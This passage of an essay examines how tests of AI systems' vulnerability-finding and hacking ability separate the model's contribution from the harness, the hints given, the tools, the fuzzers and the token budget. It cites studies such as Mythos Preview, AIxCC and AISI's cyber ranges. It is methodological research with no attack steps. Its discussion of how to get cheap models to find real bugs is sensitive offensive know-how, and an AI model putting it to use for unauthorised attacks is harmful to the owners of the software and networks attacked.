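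Mittelman and colleagues conclude that "the stack mattered more than the model" because early attempts failed and later ones succeeded, mainly after they improved the guidance, context, tools and orchestration rather than changing the model. But they concentrated on GPT-5.5 in the later scenarios, and a model that stays the same can't explain a change in results, however important it is. To test their claim, they needed to run a weaker model in the final set-up. Guidance and tools also belong to *i* and *t*, so even if the claim were right, the harness would not account for the whole effect. The post gives no separate result for any of the improvements.

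Niels Provos made a similar argument on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. In 1998, Provos added code to OpenBSD that contained the 27-year-old bug Mythos Preview later found. To see whether cheaper models could find it too, Provos built a workflow on IronCurtain, his open-source research framework. A central agent reads a running journal of the investigation, but not the code under test, and chooses which specialised agent to start next. Each agent starts with an empty context window and loads what it needs from saved files.

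In the first trial, Provos directed the workflow at the code that held the known bug. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the bug but could not confirm it by running a test. Provos then confirmed it using Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, with some manual guidance, and used the experience to improve the workflow. The OpenBSD result therefore doesn't show that the workflow could have reproduced the discovery on its own.

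Later runs provide better evidence. With Claude Opus 4.6, the workflow found a previously unreported vulnerability in a widely used media framework, although the full test again needed human guidance. Provos then replaced Claude with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and kept the same harness. GLM found an 18-year-old flaw in another library. A smaller model based on Qwen 3.5 could not run the workflow.

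These runs show that finding old, serious bugs doesn't require the most advanced models. We can't tell how much the workflow added, because Provos reports no run of GLM on the same library in a plain command loop. We also can't compare Claude with GLM, because they searched different software. Provos accepts that model quality sets a minimum level of capability, and switched to Claude Opus 4.7 to analyse how serious GLM's discovery was.

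### The same company's harness, first and then last

Alias Robotics sells a cybersecurity model, alias1, and develops a harness called CAI. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), its staff tested both in contests where each side attacks the other's computer while defending its own.

In one set of contests, all the models ran in CAI for 20 minutes on ten machines. Against GPT-5, alias1 won on two machines, tied on four and lost on four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won on three, tied on five and lost on two. With the harness held constant, alias1 performed about as well as both models.

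In another set of contests, alias1 ran in CAI while its opponents ran in other harnesses, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. CAI with alias1 scored 751 points, more than 2.6 times the next best total. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues infer that the harness plays a critical role, but both the model and the harness differed between opponents, so their effects can't be separated in these contests.

The figure of 2.6 is also weakly supported. It comes from two machines in the easiest category, the same two on which alias1 had beaten GPT-5 when both ran in CAI. The 751 points combine CAI's best scores from four matches, whereas each opponent had only one. On average, CAI took 69.6% of the points, while Claude Code and Codex each took 42.6% in their matches, a ratio of about 1.6.

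Several of the same researchers later ran a better experiment. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the company's newer models, alias2-mini, in five harnesses on the same 33 Cybench puzzles. Each puzzle had the same time limit in every harness. Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent, so the figures here come from its main results.

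| Harness | Type | Solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | General coding agent | 15 | $5,122 |
| Codex | General coding agent | 15 | $1,713 |
| Mistral Vibe | General coding agent | 10 | $970 |
| GCAI | Small cybersecurity harness | 10 | $1,279 |
| CAI | Cybersecurity harness | 7 | $727 |

The choice of harness more than doubled the number of puzzles solved, and the company's own CAI solved the fewest. CAI had a smaller budget, with limits of $10 and 100 turns per run, which may explain part of the shortfall. Claude Code and Codex tied for the most puzzles solved, but Claude Code cost three times as much.

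GCAI's developers tuned it to Cybench by having a language model repeatedly rewrite the harness, using an automatic test to keep each new version only if it scored better on the benchmark's training tasks. GCAI still solved five fewer puzzles than two general coding agents. Tuning may have improved it over its earlier versions, but didn't make it better than a well-developed general-purpose harness.

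Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose a model of medium ability because they expected a frontier model to solve the easier puzzles in any harness, which would reduce the differences. The gap between 7 and 15 may therefore overstate how much the harness matters for the strongest models.

They also argue that different harnesses complement each other. Four of them together solved 17 puzzles, and 19 when they ran in parallel with a shared file of notes. But four attempts with the same harness might also have solved more than one attempt, and the experiment has no such baseline. The shared notes can't explain all of the later gain either. Of the five puzzles the paper lists as solved only in the run with shared notes, CAI solved three without reading or writing any notes. (The paper also lists one loss, but five gains and one loss don't add up to a rise from 17 to 19.) Chance probably accounts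 for some of the difference.

### Several models crossed with several harnesses

A crossed experiment runs every model in every harness, so that a result does not depend on one favourable pairing. David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, did this with three models and five arrangements of agents. They tested each combination on 20 small vulnerable programs, with and without source code, for a total of 600 runs. The prompts and tools stayed the same. A run succeeded only if the agents named the right type of vulnerability and a program confirmed the exploit.

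Across the five arrangements, Kimi K2 succeeded in an average of 52.0% of runs, GPT-5.2 in 50.0% and Claude Opus 4 in 47.5%. The arrangements' success rates, averaged over the three models, ranged from 36.7% to 64.2%. The choice of arrangement mattered more than the choice of model in this experiment, but the three models were close in ability. A much weaker or stronger model would have widened the range between models.

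The best arrangement ran three workers independently and kept the strongest result. A single agent reached 50.8%. Three workers make three attempts, and the reported costs imply that this arrangement spent about three times as much per run as the single agent, so some of its advantage is due to the inference budget, *b*. The arrangement's lead was 20 points without source code and about 7 points with it.

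More elaborate coordination helped little. An arrangement with two branches reached 51.7%, and one in which three agents voted reached 45.8%. The worst arrangement used a central planner, which listed possible vulnerabilities but passed only the first to a specialist for testing. The single agent, by contrast, worked down its list until a test succeeded. A model that ranked the right vulnerability second could therefore fail under the planner, and results from this harness understated the model's ability.

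The programs were only 15 to 44 lines long, so the agents needed almost no memory handling. The results are good evidence about how to divide a small task among agents, but they don't show how much a harness adds when a model has to search a large codebase or spend hours inside a network.

### When a richer harness adds little

Software engineering offers more evidence on whether strong models still need elaborate harnesses. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores on software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a harness of roughly 100 lines and 77.6% in a far more elaborate one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. The scores come from different sources, and the survey covers more harnesses for the older model, which alone would tend to widen its range.

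*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) also found that changing the harness had a small effect on a model's pass rate, between 0 and 8 percentage points. Only the largest difference was clearly distinguishable from chance. However, the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. The choice of harness may therefore still matter to an attacker or defender with a limited budget, even when it barely changes the success rate.

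Weaker models seem to benefit more from their harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a benchmark of model and harness combinations in which weaker models' results depended more on the harness. In hacking, according to *Cochise*, a minimal harness may be enough for a frontier model, while explicit structure has improved smaller models' results on tasks involving several computers. This pattern fits Booz Allen's result with Sonnet and would make harness design especially important to people who can run only small models.

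*Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 combinations in which the ranking of frontier models reversed between harnesses. It cites another in which the harness changed a model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. A richer harness helps only if it fixes a failure that still occurs. Strong models may no longer need reminders to test their code, but they still have a finite context window, and one agent can't read hundreds of repositories.

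### How training mixes the model with the harness

A tester can swap either the model or the harness, but the two are harder to separate when a developer trains the model in the developer's own harness. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in a harness, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make successful sequences of actions more likely. The model can learn the names and formats of that harness's tools, and how to continue after the harness has compressed its context.

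Suppose a developer trains model *m* in harness *h*₀. If *m* scores higher in *h*₀ than in another harness, *h*₀ may be better designed, or *m* may simply be more familiar with it. To tell which, a tester can run models from several developers in both harnesses. If nearly all of them do better in *h*₀, it is probably better designed. If each does best in its own developer's harness, familiarity is the more likely explanation.

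A developer's own harness is not always the best one for its model, as alias2-mini's low score in CAI shows. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't state which harness, if any, the developer used in training, so the result isn't a direct test of whether familiarity with a harness matters.

Training can also teach a model to do things that the harness used to make it do. A harness designer might have added a stage that made the model test each suspected bug and revise its theory after a failed test. Cloudflare reports that Mythos Preview does this on its own. If a developer trains such a behavior into a model, removing that stage from the harness will barely change the score. This ablation would show that the model no longer needs the stage, but not that the behavior is unimportant. Booz Allen expects models to evaluate their own performance and adapt with less outside orchestration within two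 to three years.

The model can also influence the harness. Mythos Preview helped Cloudflare's engineers adapt their harness, and a language model wrote successive versions of GCAI. A tester who compares models in a harness that one of them helped write should therefore disclose this and ideally repeat the comparison in one that none of them helped write.

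## Tools, hints and narrowed targets

Testers choose the information *i* that a system gets about its target and the programs *t* that it can run. Either choice can change which system looks best. The clearest measurements of this effect come from fuzzing, because researchers can change the seeds and keep everything else the same.

Klees and colleagues started fuzzers from an empty file and from one small valid file, and ran them for 24 hours, generally at least 30 times. These are the median numbers of crashing inputs:

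| Program | Fuzzer | Empty seed | Valid seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| nm | AFL | 448 | 23 |
| nm | AFLFast | 1,239 | 24 |
| cxxfilt | AFL | 540.5 | 572.5 |
| cxxfilt | AFLFast | 1,400 | 1,364 |
| FFmpeg | AFL | 382.5 | 102 |
| FFmpeg | AFL without coverage tracking | 0 | 5,000 |

On nm, AFLFast found 791 more crashing inputs than AFL with the empty seed, but only one more with the valid seed. The interaction between fuzzer and seed is therefore 791 − 1 = 790, nearly all of AFLFast's advantage. The seed hardly mattered on cxxfilt, but on FFmpeg it determined which fuzzer did better. AFL without coverage tracking found nothing there when it started from an empty file, but far more than ordinary AFL when both started from a valid video.

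Both fuzzers did much worse on nm when they started from a valid file, so a tester can't assume that extra information raises the score.

Schloegel and colleagues found that the artifact for PolyFuzz, a fuzzer for programs written in more than one language, gave PolyFuzz better starting inputs (seeds) than its rival Atheris on one image-processing target. PolyFuzz's folder held 58 seed files and Atheris's held 39. When they ran PolyFuzz on each folder, PolyFuzz's seeds reached 814 edges (jumps between blocks of code) before any fuzzing, and Atheris's reached 218. The PolyFuzz team replied that they had not kept the seeds from their experiments but had given every fuzzer the benchmark's seeds. The published comparison may therefore have been fair, but nobody can check this without the original seeds.

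Of the 150 papers in the same audit, eight used different seeds for different fuzzers, some for good reasons, and another 45 didn't make clear whether the seeds were the same. Four papers gave their new fuzzer extra time to analyse the program or prepare seeds before the timed run began. An AI test has the same problem if someone ranks the files in advance and leaves that work out of the inference budget.

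A tester should measure and report any head start. In an AI test, the effect of a hint is the difference between two scores:

*S*(*m*, *h*, *t*, *i*₁, *b*) − *S*(*m*, *h*, *t*, *i*₀, *b*)

where *i*₁ includes the hint and *i*₀ does not.

### Small models and isolated functions

In April 2026, days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Aisle published a test in which small, cheap models recognised some of the bugs Mythos Preview had found. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), concluded that the advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model. Aisle sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

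One of the bugs was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing server. Fort gave eight models only the function that contained it, with a note that the function handles credentials from the network and that the sender sets the length of one field. Each model received a single request and had no tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. However, the note was a strong hint, because the flaw is that the code never checks that field's length.

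The 27-year-old OpenBSD bug was much harder. It depends on sequence numbers wrapping around after they pass their maximum, and the prompt included an instruction to consider wraparound. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained the complete bug. Kimi K2 explained part of it, and Fort graded the other six between B+ and F. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code secure.

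A reader then gave the repaired FreeBSD function to one of the models, which still reported a vulnerability. Fort responded by running seven models on both the vulnerable and repaired versions, usually three times each. They reported a bug in all 20 runs on the vulnerable code, but also in 13 of the 19 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b judged both versions correctly in every run.

This control changes what the original result means. A model that reports a bug in both versions has not distinguished them. Taking all seven models together, a report of a bug multiplies the odds that the code is vulnerable by

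(20/20) / (13/19) ≈ 1.5

If one function in 1,000 contained such a bug, a report would raise the chance that a given function had one to only about one in 700. The real chance is probably somewhat higher, since a recently repaired function looks more suspicious than ordinary code. Still, scanning a whole operating system with these models in this way would produce mostly false reports.

Fort accepts this and argues that it shows why the surrounding system matters. He also calls the results an upper bound on what the models could achieve in an autonomous search. The hints support that claim, but the missing tools weaken it, because a model that could run the code might have rejected some of its own false reports.

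### Who narrows the search

Fort's defence of the narrow test is that a good harness supplies the same narrowing itself, by choosing promising code and passing it to the model in small pieces. Critics answer that choosing the code is the hard part. The disagreement is easier to see if the chance of finding a bug is split into three factors:

P(find) = P(examine the right code) × P(recognise the bug there) × P(keep the finding after checks)

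Fort's first test set the first factor to 1, helped with the second by giving hints, and left out the third.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, measured the effect of narrowing directly in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Its researchers asked five models to find vulnerabilities in either a whole file or only the function that contained the bug, eight times each. For the FreeBSD flaw, four of the models ranked the right function first and explained part of the mechanism in 2 of 32 runs with the whole file and 22 of 32 with only the function. These totals exclude the fifth model, DeepSeek R1, because its counts are inconsistent. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD bug in all eight runs with the whole file. With only the function, it identified at least two of the bug's three components in all eight runs, but all three in only one.

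Semgrep concluded that no model found either bug without extremely revealing hints. Its FreeBSD results were better than that suggests, since models often found the bug when given the vulnerable function without a description of the flaw. The results still show that narrowing the target can matter more than the choice among these models.

A model, rather than a person, can narrow the search within a file. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security, which also sells a bug-finding product, had the model under test divide a file into chunks and then started a separate agent on each chunk. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD bug in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 never found it. Both models only partly succeeded on two other bugs from Anthropic's announcement, in FFmpeg and the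 encryption library wolfSSL.

This is good evidence for Fort's argument as it applies within a single file, but it doesn't show how a system would pick that file from thousands. Vidoc also doesn't say how many false reports came from the other chunks.

*System Over Model* (2026), Fort's follow-up, tried to remove the need to pick a target. It presented nano-analyzer, a simple scanner that examines every file separately. The scanner asks the model to describe the file's possible weak points in one request and to look for bugs in another, then uses several further rounds to try to reject false findings. The model can search the repository for text but can't run any code.

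Fort first tested six models on the complete file that held the FreeBSD flaw. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and correctly reported that it was absent in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired file. GPT-OSS-20b had been wrong about the repaired function in all three of its earlier runs, but was right in all three runs in the scanner. This supports the claim that a harness can correct a weak model. But the improvement may be smaller than it looks, because a run on the repaired file counted as correct if it reported nothing related to the known bug, even if it reported other bugs that didn't exist.

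The scanner then ran GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, on about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of findings passed its checks. With the help of coding assistants, Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. All of the weekend's experiments cost less than $100 in model fees. Cheap models can therefore find unknown bugs without anyone telling them where to look. But the review contributed to this result, and the fees exclude the reviewers' time. The follow-up reports no test on the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug, which most of the small models had failed on even with a hint.

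*System Over Model, Tested*, by a security trainer who blogs as clearbluejar, describes rerunning the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the vulnerable one. Gemma 4 31B produced 30 findings that passed all the checks, but only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the known flaw. GPT-OSS-20b detected the known flaw, but the scanner's voting step discarded it.

These misses were partly bad luck. On repeated scans of the vulnerable file, Gemma found the flaw all 17 times, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived the voting in 11 of 14 repeats. False reports were the more persistent problem. An extra stage, which asked the same model whether an attacker could reach each suspected bug, cut Gemma's 30 findings to five. In a separate test, the stage kept the real flaw all five times. These results are encouraging for the harness, but no single run started with the 50 files and ended with a short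 list that contained the flaw.

The number of false reports grows with the amount of code. If a scanner wrongly reported a bug in just 1% of 35,000 files, someone would have 350 false reports to read. The comparison with Mythos Preview also needs this number for Mythos Preview itself. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that its published successes may not be representative, because the false-alarm rate of its unfiltered output is unknown. (Bruce Schneier, who runs the site, is reportedly an adviser to Aisle.)

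Aisle later credited itself and Mythos Preview with three FreeBSD vulnerabilities each over roughly the same period. The tally compares whole organisations, including their staff, and doesn't show how much a small model could do.

A better experiment would use repositories with serious bugs that became known only after the developers had frozen their harness and prompts. Some of the bugs should be as subtle as the one in OpenBSD. Testers would run a small model and a Mythos-class model in the same harness on entire repositories, with equal budgets and no hints, and count how many reports a reviewer must read before reaching each real bug. If the two models' reports were about equally useful, Fort would be right that the harness can narrow the search. The critics would be right if the small model succeeded only after testers gave it the function containing the bug. In an additional run, the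 stronger model could choose functions for the small model to examine, to test whether choosing the code is the step that requires the stronger model.

### Five kinds of information

"With hints" is too vague a description of a test, because different hints remove different work:

| Information supplied | Work it removes |
|---|---|
| Location, such as a file or function | Searching the rest of the code |
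| Class of bug | Considering other kinds of flaw |
| Description of the flaw | Discovering it |
| Source code instead of only a compiled program | Reconstructing what the program does |
| Login credentials | Getting a first foothold in the network |

*Location* is the best-measured hint, thanks to Semgrep's comparison of files and functions. A recent code change is also a location hint, since it narrows the search to the few lines that might have introduced a bug.

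It is harder to decide whether naming the *class of bug* counts as a hint, because harnesses often contain general security advice. Nano-analyzer's prompts concentrate on memory errors but are the same for every file, whereas "Consider wraparound" applies to one bug. A practical test is whether the tester would have written the same prompt without knowing the answer. By this test, advice for every file is part of the harness, and advice for one bug is information about the target.

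Giving the model a *description of the flaw* changes the task entirely. A description suits a test of exploit writing, such as ExploitGym, but a test of finding unknown bugs can't provide one.

Giving agents the target's source code can make the harness seem less important. In David and Gervais's experiment, the best arrangement of agents outperformed the single agent by much less when the agents had source code than when they didn't.

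Credentials matter most in network tests. Booz Allen supplied a login in only some of the attempts behind its September ranking, so it could show that only Mythos could take control without one and still learn something about how the other models behave once inside.

Testers could run each model at several levels of information, for example giving it the whole repository, then only the relevant file, then the function, and finally a description of the flaw. The least information a model needs to succeed is more informative about its ability than a single score. Each attempt has to start in a fresh session, or the model may carry over what it learned at another level.

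### When a tool finds the bug

Suppose a model starts a fuzzer from the command line, and an hour later the fuzzer crashes the program. This can easily happen in practice. Anthropic's researchers, for example, gave Claude Opus 4.6 fuzzers and debuggers for a bug search in February 2026. The crash alone doesn't show whether the model wrote an excellent fuzz target for code that nobody had tested or typed a command that any engineer would have tried.

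Three runs at equal total cost would separate these possibilities:

1. Run the fuzzer without a model, using the project's existing fuzz targets and seeds.
2. Let the model write the fuzz target and seeds, then leave the fuzzer to run alone.
3. Let the model work with the fuzzer throughout.

The improvement from run 1 to run 2 measures what the model adds by setting up the search, and any further improvement in run 3 measures what it adds during the search. The fuzzer-only run should get extra computing time that costs as much as the tokens the other runs use. Otherwise, the model's apparent contribution includes the effect of a larger budget.

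For some software, years of fuzzing already give a rough baseline for what a fuzzer can find without the model. If a bug survived continuous fuzzing, the same fuzzer would probably not have found it in one more afternoon. But this holds only for code that the existing fuzz targets reach. A fuzzer might very easily find a bug in other code once someone writes a new target. If the model wrote that target, it deserves credit for the target but not for difficult reasoning about the bug.

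### Fuzzers and language models in the AI Cyber Challenge

The largest body of evidence on this question comes from AIxCC, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched real software for planted bugs for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), whose authors include members of more than one finalist team, analyses the systems' code and results.

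BugBuster, a system from the team 42-b3yond-6ug, relied on traditional fuzzing and program analysis to find bugs, and used language models only for supporting jobs such as writing seeds. It earned 70.1 points for inputs that proved a vulnerability existed, the second-highest score. The overall winner, Team Atlanta, combined many fuzzers and language-model agents and earned 79.6. No other team earned more than 54.3, including four whose systems used language models to write such inputs directly.

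This shows that fuzzing was still a very strong baseline in 2025, but the points are a poor measure of what language models added. Reliability explains most of the gap in the overall scores, and two of the systems that BugBuster beat stopped making much progress partway through the final, possibly because they ran out of disk space. The result also varied by programming language, with BugBuster second on C programs but fifth on Java programs.

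Most of the systems also mixed the two methods. Six teams used language models to write seeds for the fuzzers. Five passed their agents' output to fuzzers, including failed attempts, in the hope that a small mutation would turn a near miss into a crash. Three systems also passed information from the fuzzers to the agents. If a fuzzer mutates a model's failed attempt into a working one, it makes little sense to credit only the fuzzer.

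A later system shows how misleading such credit can be. The team behind *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* had found 28 vulnerabilities in the competition, six of them previously unknown, and then rebuilt its system. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingBrain V2*, tested the new version on the final's 40 bugs in C and C++ programs. It has a background fuzzer that searches broadly and a targeted fuzzer that works on suspicious code alongside a language-model agent. Together they found 36 bugs. The paper records which fuzzer found each bug, and also what happened when the researchers removed either one:

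| Measure | Background fuzzer | Targeted fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs credited to it in the full system | 21 | 15 |
| Bugs found by the system without it | 35 | 19 |
| Bugs lost by removing it | 1 | 17 |

When each bug is credited to the fuzzer that found it first, the background fuzzer looks more important. Yet removing it lowers the number of bugs found by only one, which could easily be chance. The results are compatible because the two fuzzers can find many of the same bugs, and the background fuzzer usually finds them first. If the sets of bugs stayed the same between runs, the overlap would be 35 + 19 − 36 = 18 bugs. Without the background fuzzer, however, the average time per successful search rose from 12 to 24 minutes for bugs in recent code changes, and from 18 to 31 minutes for searches of a whole program.

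A language model also writes seeds for the background fuzzer, so the 19 bugs that remained without the targeted fuzzer are not a fuzzer-only result. Some of these bugs may have been easy for any fuzzer. The system found six in the network analyser Wireshark in 23 seconds or less each. The paper's ablations don't include a plain fuzzer with ordinary seeds, which would show how many of the 19 needed a language model. The targeted fuzzer matters most for difficult bugs. The full system found 9 of the 12 bugs that the researchers classed as hard, while the version without the targeted fuzzer found none of them.

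Sheng and colleagues also compare FuzzingBrain V2's 36 bugs with the 29 that Team Atlanta found in the competition. V2 received the correct fuzz target and sanitizer (the tool that detects a particular class of error) for each bug, while the competing systems had to cover all the combinations. Wireshark alone had 47 fuzz targets. The correct pair reveals something about the bug's location and class. V2 also used newer models than were available to the 2025 finalists. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 is a closer comparison because it received the same pairs. It found 26 bugs, but it also had up to two hours of human guidance per bug.

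### Tools that let a model look inside a running program

Other tools let the model observe what a program does, instead of searching for bugs themselves. An early example was EnIGMA, a hacking agent from 2024, which let a model keep a debugger or a server connection open between commands, so that it could inspect a paused program, think, and then continue. The EnIGMA paper reported that these interactive tools substantially helped models with hacking puzzles. By the AIxCC final a year later, finalists were giving their agents debuggers, records of which code had run, and logs from the running program.

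Sheng and colleagues measured the effect of such feedback by removing FuzzingBrain V2's dynamic analysis tools, which show the agent what happened when the program ran. Without them, the system found 28 bugs instead of 36, and only one hard bug instead of nine. In one hard case, the tools showed after about 40 attempts that the agent's inputs were not reaching the vulnerable function, and the agent changed its approach.

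Those eight bugs can't be credited to the tools alone, because a report that an input missed its target is useful only if something can work out a better input. Sheng and colleagues kept the models fixed in their ablations, so the results don't show how much the tools' value depends on the model. Repeating the ablation with a weaker model would test this. If that model gained little from the tools, the 36 bugs would reflect an interaction between tools and model, and it would be meaningless to credit each with a share of them.

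## Tokens, time and repeated attempts

The inference budget *b* can also decide which system looks best. When Klees and colleagues started AFL and AFLFast on nm from three sample files, AFLFast led after 6 hours with a median of 4 crashing inputs to AFL's 0. After 24 hours, AFL led by 14 to 8. Both differences were statistically significant. (The paper's introduction swaps the two fuzzers, but the detailed results and their graph agree on this order.)

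On the image converter gif2png, the median AFL run had found no crashing inputs after 13 hours, while AFLFast had found nearly 40. By 24 hours AFL had reached 39 and AFLFast about 50, a difference that was not statistically significant over thirty runs of each. A researcher who stopped at 13 hours would have concluded that AFL could find nothing in this program. Of the 32 papers in the review, 11 used time limits of around 6 hours or less.

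An AI test has produced a similar reversal. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, gave agents twelve core components of Windows without source code and counted the distinct bugs that each agent could prove with a crash. They ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with three different disassemblers, tools that turn a compiled program back into readable code. These are the average numbers of bugs across all twelve targets:

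| Disassembler | After 1M output tokens per target | After 2M |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 46 | 70 |
| IDA Pro | 46 | 85 |
| Binary Ninja | 41 | 87 |

Binary Ninja came first with a budget of 2 million tokens but would have come last with 1 million. The order at 2 million is uncertain, because two of the twelve targets account for about two thirds of its lead over Ghidra. Still, a tester who stopped at 1 million tokens would have had no reason to think that a better disassembler helps.

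### Work done before the clock starts

Budgets can also differ between the systems in one comparison. Schloegel and colleagues' *SoK* found that 8 of 150 fuzzing papers (5%) gave one fuzzer more resources than another. Four were the papers with uncounted preparation time. Two used different numbers of processor cores, and in one of these the new fuzzer had twice as many as the fuzzers it was compared with. Another gave every fuzzer the same number of program executions instead of the same time, which helped slow fuzzers. The last gave the extra resources to an existing method, which was harmless. The audit did not cover manual tuning, which can be just as unfair.

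In an AI test, mapping the target's code or writing fuzz targets for it belongs in the run's budget, just as ranking its files does, whether a model or a person does the work. Other preparation serves every target, such as writing the harness's prompts or tuning it on practice tasks. If this general work costs *F*, each target costs a further *c*, and the system attacks *N* targets, the average cost per target is

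*c* + *F*/*N*

A company that scans thousands of repositories can almost ignore *F*, but *F* may be most of the cost of attacking a single network unless someone has already published a suitable harness.

Tests on known bugs can hide both kinds of cost. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that reproducing a known finding is useful for checking that a system still works, but not for estimating the cost of discovery. If testers point a model at the right subsystem, their cost estimate excludes the failed runs the model might have needed to find it.

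### What a larger budget adds

The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with much larger budgets than usual. The institute allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and its partner Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. For a fixed model and harness, this means

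*S* ≈ *α* + *β* log₂ *b*

where *β* is the gain from each doubling. Going from 10 to 50 million tokens is about 2.3 doublings, so the same gain again would take 250 million tokens. The rule can only hold over a limited range, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

Models released in or around November 2025 gained more from large budgets than older ones did. In the formula, they have a larger *β*, so the measured gap between an old and a new model depends on where the tester stops:

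(*α*₁ − *α*₂) + (*β*₁ − *β*₂) log₂ *b*

A small budget can make two generations look much closer than they are.

*β* reflects the harness as well as the model, because such long runs also depend on how the harness compresses earlier steps. The institute says it cannot precisely separate the contributions of harness design and model capability, but it points out that different models ran in the same type of harness, which suggests that the ability to use a long run depends on the model. That is good evidence about the difference between models. To find out how much of any one model's gain depends on the compression, the institute would have to repeat the long runs with a different method of handling memory.

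The institute's later study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that all ten models tested on 71 hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. The study counted a gain of just one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as improvement, so some of the models may have barely been improving.

"The Last Ones", the AI Security Institute's 32-step network range, allows a rough comparison between a better model and a bigger token budget. The institute reports that with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22, according to the institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview. Eighteen months of model development therefore added about 8 steps at a fixed budget, while a tenfold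 increase in budget added about 6 for Opus 4.6. Nobody ran GPT-4o beyond 10 million tokens, so we don't know whether it could have used the larger budget.

At 100 million tokens, three of the five models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* were still improving on this range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, probably because it could not get past some step. A newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but near the top, with few steps left. A flat curve therefore shows that more tokens won't help in this harness, but it doesn't show why. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier one in 3 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute, but ten attempts each are too few to establish a real difference.

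### Many attempts at the same task

A tester or attacker can also spend a larger budget on fresh attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.1, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% in ten attempts and 90% in 22. With *p* = 0.01, reaching 90% takes 230 attempts, and with *p* = 0 the chance stays at zero however many attempts are made.

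An attacker can therefore run an older model more often to get much the same effect as a newer model that solves the same tasks more reliably, but repetition doesn't help with tasks the older model never solves. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that newer models solved more of the hacking puzzles in at least two of five runs, and were also more reliable on the puzzles they could solve. Both gains were largest on the harder puzzles.

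The formula often promises too much because tasks differ. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the others. Its average success rate is 10%, but ten attempts at each task would solve

½ × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 45%

of them, not 65%, and no number of attempts would solve more than half. Testers should apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results. Bugs differ in the same way. When Klees and colleagues traced the crashes in one program to nine bugs, every 24-hour run had found the same three, and no run had found all nine.

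Attempts at a single task may not be independent. If the harness has a broken tool or the model always misreads the prompt the same way, every attempt fails for the same reason. On a live network, a failed attempt can alert defenders, who may then block the next one, so repetition was easier on the institute's undefended ranges than it would be against a guarded company. Shared notes can instead help later attempts by letting them build on earlier ones.

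It's unclear whether a fixed token budget is better used in one long run or split across several short ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared the two, though not on hacking tasks. Its closest test was TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Models solved 66% of them with 10 million tokens in a single run, and 72% when ten runs shared those tokens. Splitting helped only when the total budget exceeded roughly 5 million tokens, because each run needed enough to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with it. On a range with 32 dependent steps, short runs would probably do worse still, because each one would have to start again from the beginning.

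### Recognising a success

All these calculations count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. An attacker benefits only if they can tell which attempt succeeded. Someone who makes 22 attempts but has to pick one result at random has the same 10% chance as someone who makes a single attempt.

The success of many attacks is easy to verify, because gaining administrative control of a network or capturing a flag proves that the attack worked. A crash is also easy to check automatically. But a flaw that lets one user read another user's files may not crash anything, and someone has to understand the program's rules to recognize it as a flaw.

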